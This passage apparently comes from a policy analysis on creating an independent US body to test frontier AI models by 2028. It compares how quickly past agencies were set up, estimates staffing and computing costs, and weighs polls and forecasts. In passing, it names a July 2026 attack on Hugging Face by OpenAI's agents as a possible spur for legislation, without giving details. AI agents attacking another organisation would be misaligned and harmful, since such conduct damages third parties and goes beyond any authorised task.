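| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nearly 3 years after public hearings on reactor cooling began | 3 months | Yes |
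| National Transportation Safety Board, as a separate agency | No single crisis | 3 months | Yes |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | 8 months after Enron's bankruptcy | 9 months | No |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed | 12 months | Some |
| The Center, set up without a law | – | 12 months from its announcement to its first published model test | A few |

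Agencies that inherited staff got started at least six months sooner. A law that builds on the Center could have testers at work within a few months, while a new commission would first need commissioners and would probably take about a year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened on time in July 2011 but could not use all its powers until it got a director in January 2012.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the closest event so far to a crisis that could prompt Congress to create the body. If Congress took 8 to 22 months to respond, as it did after the collapses of Enron and Lehman, a law would come between March 2027 and May 2028. If the body then took 3 to 12 months to open, it would open between June 2027 and May 2029, so past timelines suggest the 2028 deadline is achievable.

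That comparison is too optimistic, because it includes only crises that led to an agency. Enron and Lehman also cost investors and taxpayers far more than the Hugging Face attack has cost anyone, and in both cases the president signed the law willingly. Even the accounting law faced strong resistance until the telephone company WorldCom disclosed another huge fraud in June 2002. President Bush signed the law five weeks later.

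### Staff and money

No bill's sponsors have published a detailed account of what full testing would cost. The estimate below assumes five frontier developers, each producing eight important models a year, six for release and two for internal use only. It covers four areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, AI research, and resistance to misuse. Three testers work on each area for four weeks, close to the 20 business days the European code of practice recommends. That comes to 48 person-weeks per model and 1,920 a year. If a tester works 44 weeks a year, the monitor needs 44 testers.

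| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who run tests | 44 at $300,000 | $13.2 million |
| Engineers who build new tests | Another 44 | $13.2 million |
| Lawyers, security officers, editors and managers | 44 at $200,000 | $8.8 million |
| Computing | $372,000 per model | $14.9 million |
| Secure test environments | A guess | $10 million |
| Outside specialists and laboratory work | A guess | $10 million |
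| **Total** | | **$70.1 million** |

The computing estimate is based on the UK AI Security Institute's costs of about $10 for a run of 50 million tokens and $168 for an attack on its simulated company network. For each model, ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost $100,000, and 120 network attacks at $200 each would add $24,000. The total is tripled to cover trial runs and experiments with different tools and prompts. The guess that half the engineers would build tests is based on how quickly models outgrow tests, as happened with Zero Energy.

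The estimate is at least plausible, since the British institute spends about $88 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. Each extra model released adds about $800,000, so doubling the number to 80 would bring the total to just over $100 million.

The Center's current $10 million would cover about a seventh of the estimate. The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would cover less than a third, but would nearly pay for a smaller monitor. If the two guesses in the table were halved, a monitor that tested three models a year from each developer, in only two of the four areas, would need about 30 engineers and cost roughly $25 million. It could pass the three tests for independence if the law gave it access, but it would miss many releases. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft would pay for the full program and leave about $30 million, enough to test 37 more models.

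#### Hiring takes longer than the law

Even with enough money, the Center would need time to build a staff of 88 engineers. The British institute has added roughly 35 technical staff a year since May 2024. At that pace, the Center would need 20 months to reach 88, assuming it has 30 engineers now (its headcount is unclear). To get there by the end of 2028, it would have to start hiring by the end of April 2027, about a month after the White House's planned stopgap would run out. Security clearances could slow hiring further, and 35 a year may be optimistic for an office that has lost two directors in a year and pays its staff on the ordinary federal scale.

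Congress should therefore provide the money first, in the spring 2027 spending bill, along with an exemption from the pay scale. The right to examine models could follow in the defense bill that December. The Center would spend 2027 hiring and building tests under its voluntary agreements. It would then have a year to use its new powers, about as long as the consumer bureau had to open. If the money didn't come until December, with the legal powers, the monitor would probably start 2029 with about 65 engineers, enough for the smaller program but not the full one.

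A weakness of this plan is that extra money for the Center would go to an office that the White House can stop from publishing, and an administration can also withhold money that Congress has voted. Murray and DeLauro, who are in line to lead the appropriations committees, want to restrict "pocket rescissions", in which a president asks to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress acts. Appropriators could also make part of the budget for the Commerce secretary's office conditional on the Center publishing its results.

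### Polls and forecasts

Public opinion favors action of some kind. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the exit poll grouped AI with data centers, so some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, which the permitting law now addresses. Neither question was about a testing agency. Nat Purser, whose organization supports compulsory audits, told the AP that the prospects for federal rules were better than a year ago, partly because the states have been passing their own.

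The available forecasts are of little help for 2028 because none covers whether an independent monitor will exist by then. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of a new federal AI safety requirement on private companies during 2026 at 26%. Trump's June order was voluntary, so it probably doesn't count. An earlier Manifold question, on whether Washington would set up an AI regulator before 2025, resolved to no. In December 2025, the crowd at the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the chance of substantive AI legislation at 1%, but only 26 days remained before the question's deadline.

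On Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the government would take over an AI company or project before 2029. This is the only forecast that covers the right period, but a takeover is much more drastic than monitoring. A president might also attempt one in an emergency without waiting for Congress, whereas creating an independent monitor requires a law. The forecast dates from October 2025, before the events of 2026.

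As a rough guess, a law requiring developers to admit government testers has a 20% chance of taking effect by the end of 2027. If it does, there is perhaps a 50% chance that the monitor will be testing models a year later, since developers could sue and a hostile Commerce secretary could delay the work. Together, these guesses give a 10% chance of meeting the deadline. Another incident at least as serious as Hugging Face might raise the first figure to 40%, as WorldCom's collapse helped the accounting law. Early funding and a trained staff could raise the second to 80%. With both changes, the chance of meeting the deadline would be about one in three.
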